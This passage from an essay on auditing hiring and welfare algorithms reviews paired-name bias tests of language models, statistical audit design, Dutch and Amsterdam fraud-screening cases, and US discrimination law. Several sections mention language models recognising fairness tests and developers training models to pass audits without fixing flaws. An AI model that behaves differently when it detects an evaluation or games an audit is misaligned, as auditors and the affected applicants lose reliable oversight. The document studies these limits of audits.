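Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 language models. Each model read 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real US job postings and said whether to call each candidate. The two candidates in a pair differed only in having a distinctively white or a distinctively black name. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2023, treated both candidates alike in about 94% of the pairs. In 953 pairs it chose only the white candidate, and in 443 only the black one. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12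 percentage points. McNemar's test compares the two counts and ignores the pairs in which both candidates got the same answer:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 would be significant at the usual 5% level.

A test like this would not detect the bias in the invented vendor's tool, which isn't given names but penalises career gaps. Pairing applications with and without a gap would expose the penalty, but only if the investigator thought to test for career gaps, and she would still need to know that more women than men have them. Comparing selection rates between groups would reveal the disparity even if she didn't know its cause, but it requires records of each applicant's group, which many companies don't have.

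### Why outcomes need auditing

Kim (2017), a law professor, argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that there is no substitute for checking what a system does to real people. Kim was responding to *Accountable Algorithms*, in which Kroll and colleagues called transparency a naive solution. They preferred technical tools that build a rule into a system and let outsiders verify that the system follows it, even if its code remains secret.

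Kim objects that many causes of bias lie outside the code. Women may be less productive in some workplaces because they have less access to mentors, or because colleagues harass them. Kroll and colleagues had suggested that an employer hire some low-scoring candidates at random, see how they perform and update the model. Kim points out that in such a workplace, the women hired at random would also perform worse, and the update could reinforce the bias. A well-designed system can thus discriminate because of conditions its designers did not create, and this discrimination will be visible only in its results.

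The same reasoning is an argument against relying on inspection of the training data, since a model trained on accurate records can still screen women out. But Kim's argument implies only that outcome audits are indispensable, not that they are sufficient. She concedes that an audit alone can't identify precisely when and how discrimination occurred.

Kroll and colleagues also doubted that employers could lawfully act on what an audit found. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam after learning that nearly all the promotions would go to white firefighters. Kim reads the ruling narrowly. She argues that the city had disappointed specific people who had spent time and money preparing for the exam, whereas an employer that revises its algorithm for future applicants takes nothing away from anyone.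 If she is right, an employer can lawfully correct a disparity as soon as it finds one.

### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur argue that every meaningful audit needs at least black-box access, which lets an auditor query the model and see its answers. They reason that an auditor who sees only the training data, the training procedure or the design of the untrained model can't be sure how the finished model behaves, whereas answers to queries are evidence about the finished model itself. Queries also let auditors test situations that haven't yet arisen and use the same procedure on many systems, without requiring vendors to reveal their secrets. Cen and Alur accept that auditors will often need more than black-box access.

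To decide how much more, they treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor first writes the legal requirement as a quantity g(f), which is zero or less if the model f complies. For the four-fifths guideline, g(f) could be 0.80 minus the impact ratio. She then chooses what to presume:

Presumption of compliance: H₀: g(f) ≤ 0, against H₁: g(f) > 0

Presumption of non-compliance: J₀: g(f) > 0, against J₁: g(f) ≤ 0

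The presumption stands unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. The auditor therefore bears the burden of proof if the company is presumed to comply, and the company bears it if a violation is presumed.

The first example shows why it matters to state the hypothesis exactly. A z of 4.6 all but rules out equal selection rates, but it doesn't rule out a true impact ratio of 0.80. Testing for that gives

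z = (0.21 − 0.80 × 0.30) / √[(0.21 × 0.79 + 0.80² × 0.30 × 0.70) / 1000] ≈ −1.7

If the true ratio were 0.80, a result this low would occur about 4% of the time, so the tool narrowly fails at the 5% level.

A second tool might select 300 of 1,000 men and 255 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.85. If the auditor presumes compliance, the tool passes. If she presumes non-compliance, the company has to show that the true ratio is at least 0.80, and its z-score is about 0.8 when it needs 1.6. At the same selection rates, it would need records of roughly 3,900 people in each group to reach that threshold. A company therefore benefits from handing over little data if the auditor presumes compliance, and from handing over more if she presumes non-compliance. Cen and Alur note that New York City's bias audit law calls for statistically significant results without specifying which presumption applies.

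A legislator could use this to get better evidence about outcomes without requiring access to training data. The weak point in Cen and Alur's case is their claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice. They contrast models with human recruiters, who can hide their preferences when they know they are being tested, but language models can often recognise a test too.

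### Faces and dialects

In the best-known black-box audit, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru gave photographs of parliamentarians to three commercial systems that guess a person's gender. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The researchers labelled the photographs themselves and had no access to the companies' training data. In 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions of the three systems and found far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. They also tested systems from two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. The contrast suggests that publicity led the three audited companies to improve their systems, although no outside body had the power to make them explain themselves.

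Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested language models for racial bias by signaling race through dialect instead of a face or a name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models suggested less prestigious jobs in response to African American English. They also responded more favorably to people whose race the prompt stated than to people whose race it only implied (Vohra and Ravikiran, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, 2026), so an investigator who tested only explicit labels would have missed the problem. Those models are now several generations old, but hiding someone's identity is still difficult. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment in which the prose of résumés without names revealed demographic identity across nine models.

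### Paired tests of language models in hiring

The direction of the bias in hiring tests has changed. Gao and colleagues found that no model released since 2024 significantly favoured white names. Some showed no clear gap, and others favoured black names by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. On gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men, while most newer models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

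Simple tests can miss bias that appears in realistic conditions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that models which showed little bias when told not to discriminate became biased when given details that a real employer might include: the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of black and female candidates. Colleges, such as the historically black Morehouse College, also affected the models' decisions. The models' written reasoning always gave neutral-sounding justifications, so an auditor who read only that reasoning would have missed the bias.

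The result can also depend on which decision the model makes. Keita and colleagues turned 2,484 public résumés into male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups and asked five models, in two recruiter roles, to estimate salaries. In all ten combinations, the male versions got higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. An employer that tested only interview decisions would not have seen this gap. But the versions differed in wording as well as in names, titles and pronouns. For example, the male versions might include "decisive" and the female versions "empathetic". When the researchers separated the two influences, the names, titles and pronouns accounted for between about a third and three fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect. Varying several signals together resembles real applications more closely than varying only the name, but it makes the cause of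 a gap less certain.

The most sceptical results come from Vohra and Ravikiran, who sent 40,726 requests to five current models about hiring, lending and medical triage. They had planned 36 comparisons between groups. Even without bias, about two of these would be expected to look significant at the 5% level, so they corrected for the number of tests, and no difference was significant after that. When they presented the same application under four names side by side, the models ranked all four equally every time and, when asked, described the request as a fairness test 89% of the time. Recognising the test may not explain the equal rankings, since the models also ranked identical candidates equally when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. But such an obvious test can't reveal any preference. When Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the comparison among applications of varying quality,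 the models mentioned a fairness test without being asked only 2% of the time, and there was still no clear racial gap. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as, or more than, any demographic difference they measured.

To show that their method could detect bias, they added disparities of known size to the data and recovered the larger ones. They could still have missed small real effects, and names were the only signal they tested.

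Other studies show how an auditor can mistake noise for discrimination. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models that rank applicants could react as much to irrelevant edits as to demographic ones. A paired test should therefore include pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, to measure how much scores change without a demographic difference. Comparing the best-treated group with the worst-treated can also mislead, according to *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark by Morla and colleagues. With four equally treated groups, random variation makes the gap between the highest and lowest results nearly twice as large, on average, as with two. Only four of the benchmark's 34 reported results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

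Auditors can also miss discrimination by looking at one trait at a time. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), which had a GPT model score about 361,000 invented résumés, found higher scores for women and lower ones for black men. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave black applicants an impact ratio of 0.81, just above the guideline, but black women a ratio of 0.74 compared with the highest-scoring combination of race and sex. That paper argues for a purpose-built hiring model over general ones, so its comparison of the two deserves some caution, but with any tool, the ratio for a single trait can hide a lower ratio for a combined group.

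These studies disagree because they tested different models, tasks and signals. An employer therefore can't rely on a favourable result for a model in general, and an investigator needs to test the employer's own tool with the instructions the employer gives it.

### The Dutch student grants

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents, and it used an algorithm to help choose whose homes to inspect for fraud. In June 2023, the broadcaster NOS and the investigative outlet Investico reported that DUO had accused students from ethnic minorities noticeably more often than others. The journalists didn't need access to the algorithm to see this pattern. They had spoken to 32 lawyers about 376 cases, according to Dutch News' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024).

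The consultancy PwC then confirmed it. NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) explains that the distance to the parents' home was a criterion for a visit, though a student's background was not. That distance is usually shorter for students with a migration background, so it worked as a proxy. The education minister apologised.

At that stage, the evidence on students' backgrounds was still based on surnames and assessments. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, then gave the organisation Algorithm Audit totals by origin, so nobody outside the office had to learn any individual student's origin. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), the totals showed that even among students the system rated as low-risk, those of non-European descent got more visits.

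In October 2024, a court in Overijssel refused to admit DUO's evidence against a student because indirect discrimination in the selection had made the evidence unlawful, according to the ministerial letter *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*. The government decided to repay some 10,000 students rather than wait for more lawsuits. Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025) reports €47 million in repayments, plus €14 million to carry them out. In 2026 the government set aside a further €80 million for compensation. Dutch News' *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation* reports €500 for each of about 12,000 students whom inspectors had visited and €2,000 for each of 10,000 whom DUO had penalised.

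In this case, a public body explained itself, a court judged its conduct, and the body faced consequences. Statistics about outcomes provided much of the evidence. But the case does not fully show that accountability is possible without training data, because the criteria described in the press look like rules that officials chose rather than weights that a model learned. There may have been no training data to request.

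In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined an algorithm that the tax authority used to look for fraud in childcare allowance claims. According to *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), the Institute relied only on tables that counted the algorithm's correct and incorrect decisions for each group. It couldn't query the model or see the information the model used about each person. Its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

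### What queries miss

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) object in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that querying a model leaves too much hidden. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they can easily miss unusual failures. If a model goes wrong on one application in 10,000, an auditor who submits 1,000 at random has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. A developer that knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who does find a problem may not learn its cause or how to fix it. Casper and colleagues say that with access to the training data, she could trace the problem to its source and see whether the developer had made responsible choices.

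The point about rare failures is correct, but it matters less for discrimination than for many other risks, because a disparity in selection rates is a pattern across many people. An error that affects one application in 10,000 will barely change an impact ratio, though it may be a serious wrong to the person affected. Discrimination against small groups is easier to miss. If few applicants are blind, a tool could reject all of them without much effect on its overall figures, so an auditor would have to test that group deliberately.

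Outcome data offers some protection against developers gaming an audit. A developer can prepare a model for an auditor's questions, but records of a year of real decisions show how the model treated people outside the audit.

The objection about causes is stronger, but much of it isn't about training data. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have several kinds of access, including to the model's internal workings, the code, the documentation and the developer's own test results. Karvonen and Marks used a small set of invented examples to locate patterns of activity inside several models that corresponded to race and gender, then neutralised them. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below one percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. They needed models they could open and edit, but not the developers' training data. Their repair doesn't explain how the models came to favour some candidates,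 however, and a forum that wants to know this would still have reason to ask for the data.

### When the outcome data is poor

An audit of outcomes can be only as good as the records it uses. Zaccour and colleagues tested this by simulation on two public datasets, one covering 25,835 people released from prison in Georgia and the other 221,702 low-income residents of New York State. They trained models to predict reoffending in the first and public health insurance coverage in the second, measured racial disparities on complete records they had set aside, and then repeated the measurement with worse data.

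Totals for each group were mostly reliable, even after the researchers added random noise to protect privacy, unless the sample was small or the noise extreme. Records of individuals, however, misled the simulated auditors in several ways.

| Defect in the records | Effect on the audit |
|---|---|
| Small sample | With a true gap of seven percentage points, over 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, pointed to the wrong group |
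| Missing features | Estimates became unreliable once the auditor lacked two or three minor features in the insurance data, or five to seven in the prison data |
| Values missing for the disadvantaged group only | With 1% of values missing, only 72% of estimates stayed within the range that complete records gave |
| Synthetic records in place of real ones | Estimates understated every real disparity, and one method of generating the records made all of them disappear |

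The result for synthetic records is the most worrying, because companies and consultants recommend them as a way to protect privacy.

Zaccour and colleagues also simulated an auditor who has real records but can't query the model. She trains a copy of the model on part of her sample and measures the copy's disparity on the rest. This works if she knows the type of model and its settings and has a larger sample, since some of it goes to training. Her sample has to resemble the developer's training data in structure and quality, but it needn't be the same data.

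An organisation could exploit these weaknesses by handing over a small or synthetic sample, appearing cooperative while hiding its disparities. An auditor can see that a sample is small or has blanks. To tell whether a feature is missing, she needs only a list of the model's features.

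## Why training data does not settle how a model will treat people

An investigator with poor outcome records usually cannot work out from the training data how a model treats people, because the same data can produce models that treat people very differently. This weakens the premise that the cause of discrimination lies largely in the data.

### Equally accurate models that select different people

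Suppose a vendor trains two hiring models on the same past applications, then tests both on 100 younger and 100 older applicants. In each group, 50 people are qualified.

| | Qualified, accepted | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, accepted | Total selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, younger | 40 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Model A, older | 40 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Model B, younger | 50 | 0 | 20 | 70 |
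| Model B, older | 30 | 20 | 0 | 30 |

Each model makes 40 mistakes about 200 people, so both are 80% accurate. Model A selects the two groups at the same rate, which gives an impact ratio of 1. Model B selects 30 older applicants and 70 younger ones, which gives a ratio of 0.43. It accepts every qualified younger applicant but rejects 20 of the 50 qualified older ones.

A vendor that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer model A, because accuracy counts mistakes without regard to who bears them. According to *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) defined this situation as model multiplicity, where models can be equally accurate at a task but differ in their internals. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a closely related problem underspecification.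 Several models can meet the training objective equally well but behave differently on data unlike their training data.

How much the training data leaves open depends on the type of model. The invented screener with three weights and a constant has essentially one best solution once the vendor has fixed the records, features and label, so training it twice gives nearly the same weights. A neural network has far more parameters, and many settings of them fit the records about equally well. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) concludes from earlier measurements that many predictions depend on which model someone happens to choose, not purely on the data. Largely for this reason, Cen and Alur consider training data alone insufficient for a rigorous audit.

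### Training again on the same data

Developers usually train a neural network by passing through the dataset many times, shuffling the records before each pass. A number called the random seed determines the shuffles and the network's starting weights. Retraining on the same data with different seeds therefore shows how much of a disparity is due to chance.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network on US census survey records to predict whether a person's income was high. They measured the disparity between men and women by average odds:

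average odds = (gap in true positive rates + gap in false positive rates) / 2

Model B above has true positive rates of 100% and 60% and false positive rates of 40% and 0%, so the result is 40 percentage points. For model A, the result is zero.

Researchers trained the same network 50 times with everything random, 50 times with only the starting weights varying, and 50 times with only the order of the records varying. Varying the order alone produced about as wide a spread of disparities as varying everything, while the starting weights had little effect. When runs shared the same shuffles, their disparities rose and fell almost together from one pass through the data to the next, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they shared only the starting weights, the correlation was 0.04. The instability came mainly from women with high incomes, the rarest group in the data. The network's predictions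 for them changed nearly twice as often as its predictions for anyone else.

A developer can make a model more or less biased by changing only the order of its training data. Ganesh and colleagues trained finished networks for one more pass through the same records, ordered so that the last ones included equal numbers of high- and low-income women. This reduced the disparity about as much as established methods for reducing bias do. When the last records instead included three low-income women for every high-income one, the disparity grew worse than in the ordinary network, while overall accuracy held up. An auditor with the full dataset would find identical records in both cases and would need the training logs to see what the developer had done.

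Chance also matters in larger and newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) tuned a speech-recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of recordings, changing only the random seed. The six versions' error rates differed by just 0.04 percentage points on new recordings similar to the training ones, so a developer running the usual test would have thought them interchangeable. But on a set of speakers from varied backgrounds, the error rate for black speakers, the worst-served group, differed by 4.68 points between the best and worst versions.

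The researchers also trained versions of the model with three levels of sound compression and three random seeds. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the ethnic gap, and compression for 8%. For gender and age, however, compression accounted for around 90%. The seed also mattered much less after the researchers increased the recordings to 960 hours and made them more varied. So the choice of data affects how much the result depends on chance, even where it doesn't determine the result.

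Chance also affects some measures of bias in language models more than others. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten copies of a small language model that differed only in their random seeds. It measured how often each copy assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. On one of the two tests used, the overall score varied by 3.9 percentage points between copies, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4 points.

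These results complicate the method of removing suspect records and retraining the model. If a neural network's disparity shrinks after retraining, the cause might be a change in the random seed rather than the missing records. Ginjala and colleagues measure the ethnic gap as the difference between the worst- and best-served groups' error rates, divided by the overall rate. They estimate that the gaps of two systems trained once each on 460 hours must differ by more than 0.30 before the difference exceeds what the seed can produce. An investigator should therefore retrain several times with the suspect records and several times without them, which is affordable only for small models.

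### From pretraining to deployment

Before a general-purpose language model is used to assess people, its developer pretrains it on a vast body of text and then post-trains it. A vendor or employer writes system instructions for how the model should behave, and applicants normally never see them. Someone then decides which documents to give the model and what to do with its answers.

The strongest evidence for blaming the data comes from studies of pretraining. Yahia and colleagues examined more than 780 versions of models saved during training. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the preference for stereotyped sentences formed within about the first 7% of pretraining and mostly persisted, including through post-training. It tended to be stronger where the stereotyped words appeared together more often in the pretraining text. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) makes a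 similar case for cognitive biases, which are errors of reasoning rather than prejudices about groups, although the scores varied moderately between tuning runs that differed only in random seed.

It is hard to predict a model's biases from the contents of its training data. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 recipes for pretraining data. A three-to-one blend of two datasets gave a stereotype score of 63.5%, higher than either dataset gave alone (61.9% and 61.0%). Leaving out text from Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both of their tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. The differences are mostly small, and none of the models had more than 13 billion parameters. The tests also measure which sentences a model rates as more probable, which is different from measuring whether it would reject a job applicant.

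In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models from different companies choose between two invented candidates for a vacancy, testing each model before and after post-training. The candidates' names signalled race and gender, and their graduation dates signalled age. After post-training, the models called back older candidates 3.6 percentage points less often, relative to younger ones, than before. Eight of the ten models shifted against older candidates.

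Post-training almost removed one disparity in IBM's Granite 4 and created another. Before post-training, the model called back black candidates 6.5 points less often than white ones and showed no gap by age. Afterwards, it favoured black candidates by 1.0 point and disfavoured older ones by 10.0. Google's Gemma 3 also went from a 7.1-point gap against black candidates to almost none. The researchers suspect that the age bias comes from the step in which a model learns from example answers, because age bias grew at that step in the one model family whose intermediate versions they examined. The same step improved the match between candidates and jobs the most, so a developer could easily have seen it only as an improvement.

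Post-training can also hide a disparity. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) report that tuned models look unbiased when asked openly about race, but that tuning strengthens racial stereotypes in word-association tasks. They argue that when the context is ambiguous, a tuned model does not represent race in its early layers, so its safeguards against bias probably aren't triggered. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training also explain why hiring models stopped favouring white names after 2023, but they tested only finished models, so this remains a hypothesis.

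Bone and colleagues' results mean that a rule covering only pretraining text could miss the source of an age gap. They don't weaken the case for opening training data in general, because the examples and ratings that developers use in post-training are training data too.

What happens after training is a more serious problem for the premise, because it involves no training data. *Position is Power* (2025) reports an experiment on six commercial models in which researchers placed the same demographic information in either the system instructions or the user's message. Placing it in the system instructions generally led to more biased descriptions of people. Employers' instructions can also matter in hiring, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added realistic details about the company.

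The employer also controls what the model reads. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, five models favoured female candidates. Telling them to ignore gender didn't help, but removing the candidates' names eliminated nearly all of the effect. Removing names may not work everywhere. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés for Singapore and found that the languages a candidate listed were enough to reveal ethnicity, while hobbies and activities gave clues to gender. Asking the models to explain their choices may have increased the bias.

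The choice of cut-off can also create or remove a disparity. The invented screener gave otherwise acceptable applicants with career gaps a 33% chance, so the supermarket chain's 50% cut-off excluded them. With a 30% cut-off, everyone in that example would pass and the impact ratio would rise from 0.78 to 1, without any change to the model or the 50,000 records it was trained on.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

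In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model meant to decide fairly which welfare applications deserved investigation, and the city documented each stage. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes, and over half their investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw followed the project, and their joint account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

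When Lighthouse Reports asked for the material in early 2023, the city promptly supplied documents, code and several versions of the model, but withheld individuals' records because of European data protection law. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the reporters wrote tests for officials to run on the real records. The officials sent back totals showing how many people in each group the model had flagged correctly and incorrectly, before and after the city tried to correct it. The reporters had to trust these numbers, though they saw no sign of tampering.

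Smart Check used 15 features, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and deliberately left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city admitted its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

To test the model, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show that whether it counts as fair depends heavily on how fairness is defined.

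| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and better on the last. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

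The city then reweighted the training data so that some records counted more than others. Among people labelled as worth investigating, it gave less weight to those with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. It did the reverse among people labelled as not worth investigating. As a made-up example, suppose 60 of 100 non-Western records are labelled as worth investigating. If each of those counts as 0.8 of a record and each of the other 40 counts as 1.3, the share labelled as worth investigating in the weighted data falls from 60% to 48%.

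This largely worked on the past applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags. The gap between men and women, which the city had not tried to correct, remained, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the public Algorithm Register, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

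A council of welfare recipients and their advocates called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, warned that balancing nationalities could still leave some groups, such as migrant women, worse off.

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model in a live pilot. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and it was not noticeably better at choosing them. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He wanted perhaps another year of testing, but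 in late November Rutger Groot Wassink, who was in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, though it had measured bias in their decisions too.

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse thinks the cut-off was too low, which would explain the excess flags but not the change in who was harmed by them. The applicants in the pilot may have differed from earlier ones, and with so few applications, chance may have contributed. An outsider with all 3,400 training records could not have predicted from them that the corrected model would look balanced on past applications and then be biased in the opposite direction. She might well have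 predicted that it would flag too many people, because suspicious cases were much more common in the training data than in real life, but for that she would have needed only the percentage of suspicious cases in each, not the records themselves.

### What a developer could have chosen

A defender of access can use multiplicity to argue for opening the data. If the same applications could have produced either model A or model B, the vendor did not have to release model B. It either chose the more discriminatory model or failed to look for another. An investigator with the data could train model A herself and show that it was fairer and at least as accurate. That evidence would also be relevant to the legal search for less discriminatory models.

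The argument is good, and the randomness experiments strengthen it. Ganesh and colleagues found that the versions a network passes through in a single training run vary in fairness about as much as the final networks from many separate runs. A developer can therefore compare 50 saved versions with about a fiftieth of the computing needed to train 50 networks. They showed this only for small networks, but many hiring and lending models are small. A vendor of such a model could hardly claim that looking for a fairer version was too expensive.

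The investigator would also need the training code, the settings and the order of the data. Without them, she could learn from the records which models were possible but not how the vendor arrived at model B. Developers can lose this information too. When Amsterdam reran its analysis for the reporters, it could not reproduce its own division of the records into training and test data. The alternative may also look better in hindsight than it would have been, because a model that looks fair on old records may not stay fair in use, as Amsterdam discovered.

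The investigator may not need to hold the data either. A court or regulator could order the vendor to train alternative models and report each one's accuracy and impact ratio, much as Amsterdam's officials ran the reporters' tests. The court or regulator would then have to trust the vendor's figures or find a way to check them.

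## What courts require as proof of discrimination

A court would order a vendor to train alternative models to find out whether a fairer one was available. In the US, that question comes up only at the end of a disparate impact case, and a claimant can win before reaching it.

### The steps of a disparate impact case

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as Congress amended it in 1991, sets out who must prove what in cases of race and sex discrimination at work. The applicant must first show that the employer uses a particular practice that causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less harmful practice that would serve the employer's purpose but that the employer refuses to adopt.

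To show that a practice "causes" a disparity, the applicant has to prove that the practice produced it, but not how the practice came to be that way. In the invented hiring case, she could show that the screener passes 70% of women and 90% of men. She would not have to show whether prejudiced recruiters, a shortage of records or something else led it to penalise career gaps. But if the supermarket chain's staff also reject people by hand, she has to separate the screener's effect from theirs.

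The plaintiffs in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* did not need such a history either. Duke Power required a high school diploma for its better jobs. The Supreme Court cited census figures for North Carolina showing that 34% of white men had finished high school but only 12% of black men had, a ratio of 0.35. The Court connected this gap with segregated schooling, which the company had not created. Duke Power lost because it could not show that the diploma requirement was related to job performance.

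Congress also made some allowance for opaque procedures. An applicant must normally identify the part of a hiring process that caused the disparity, but if she shows that the parts can't be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. A neural network that combines hundreds of features into one score seems to fit this exception, though a vendor might reply that an expert could separate the features by testing the model. Both arguments would be about the finished model, not its training records.

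The business necessity defence makes the training data a little more relevant. Federal guidelines from 1978 describe studies an employer can use to support this defence, such as a comparison of applicants' test scores with their later performance. Suppose the chain hires 200 people through the screener. If managers rate 70 of the 100 higher scorers as good workers but only 50 of the 100 lower scorers, the score seems to predict job performance to some extent. If the numbers are 60 and 58, the chain has little evidence to justify a tool that disadvantages women.

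Barocas and Selbst warned in 2016 that courts might too readily accept a model's accuracy as a justification. A hiring model can be very accurate at predicting whom recruiters would have interviewed and still be useless at predicting who will work well. The court therefore has to know what the model was trained to predict. That is a fact about the training data, but the court can learn it from a manual or a witness.

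| What must be shown | Who must show it | Most useful evidence | Role of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes a disparity | Applicant | Outcome data by group, tests of the model | Small |
| The practice is job-related and necessary | Employer | Scores set against later performance | The meaning of the label matters, the individual records seldom do |
| A less discriminatory alternative exists | Applicant | Accuracy and disparity of another model or practice | Often the most direct way to build one |

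Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, an employer can defend a practice by showing that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court explained that this defense, unlike business necessity, can succeed even if the employer had a less harmful way to reach its goal. An older applicant therefore can't win just by producing a fairer model, although she might use one as evidence that the employer's choice was unreasonable.

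### Proving intent

In a disparate treatment case, the claimant has to prove intent, and showing that the defendant knew about the harm is not enough. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court required proof that the state had chosen its policy at least partly because it would harm women, not merely despite knowing that it would. By this standard, a vendor that trained its model on decisions it knew to be prejudiced has not necessarily discriminated on purpose. Emails and design notes would be better evidence of the vendor's purpose than the training data.

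A system's behaviour sometimes reveals a discriminatory purpose. In 2022, the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, which hires online English tutors, over software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. An applicant had discovered this when she resubmitted the same application with a later birth date and got an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. It had programmed the age limits into the software, so no one had to explain weights learned from training data.

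### The search for a fairer model

An applicant challenging a diploma requirement might propose a skills test as the alternative, but the best alternative to a learned model may be another model, which someone has to train. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Emily Black and colleagues, builds on model multiplicity, the idea that different models can be equally accurate at the same task. If equally accurate models with smaller disparities usually exist, a company has no good business reason to use a needlessly discriminatory one. Black and colleagues argue that the law should require developers and deployers to make a reasonable search for fairer models themselves.

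Without such a duty, the applicant must prove that a fairer model would have worked as well, and this gives her the best legal argument for seeing training data. The vendor's lawyers can deny that such a model was possible, and she may be unable to show that they are wrong because she has no records to train one on, while the vendor has 50,000.

Some alternatives, such as lowering the chain's cut-off from 50% to 30%, don't require retraining. An expert with the model but not the training data could also set the weight on career gaps to zero and rescore last year's applicants. But if people with career gaps also tend to have fewer years of experience, a model retrained without the career-gap feature might put more weight on experience and recreate part of the disparity. The expert would have to retrain the model to find out how much.

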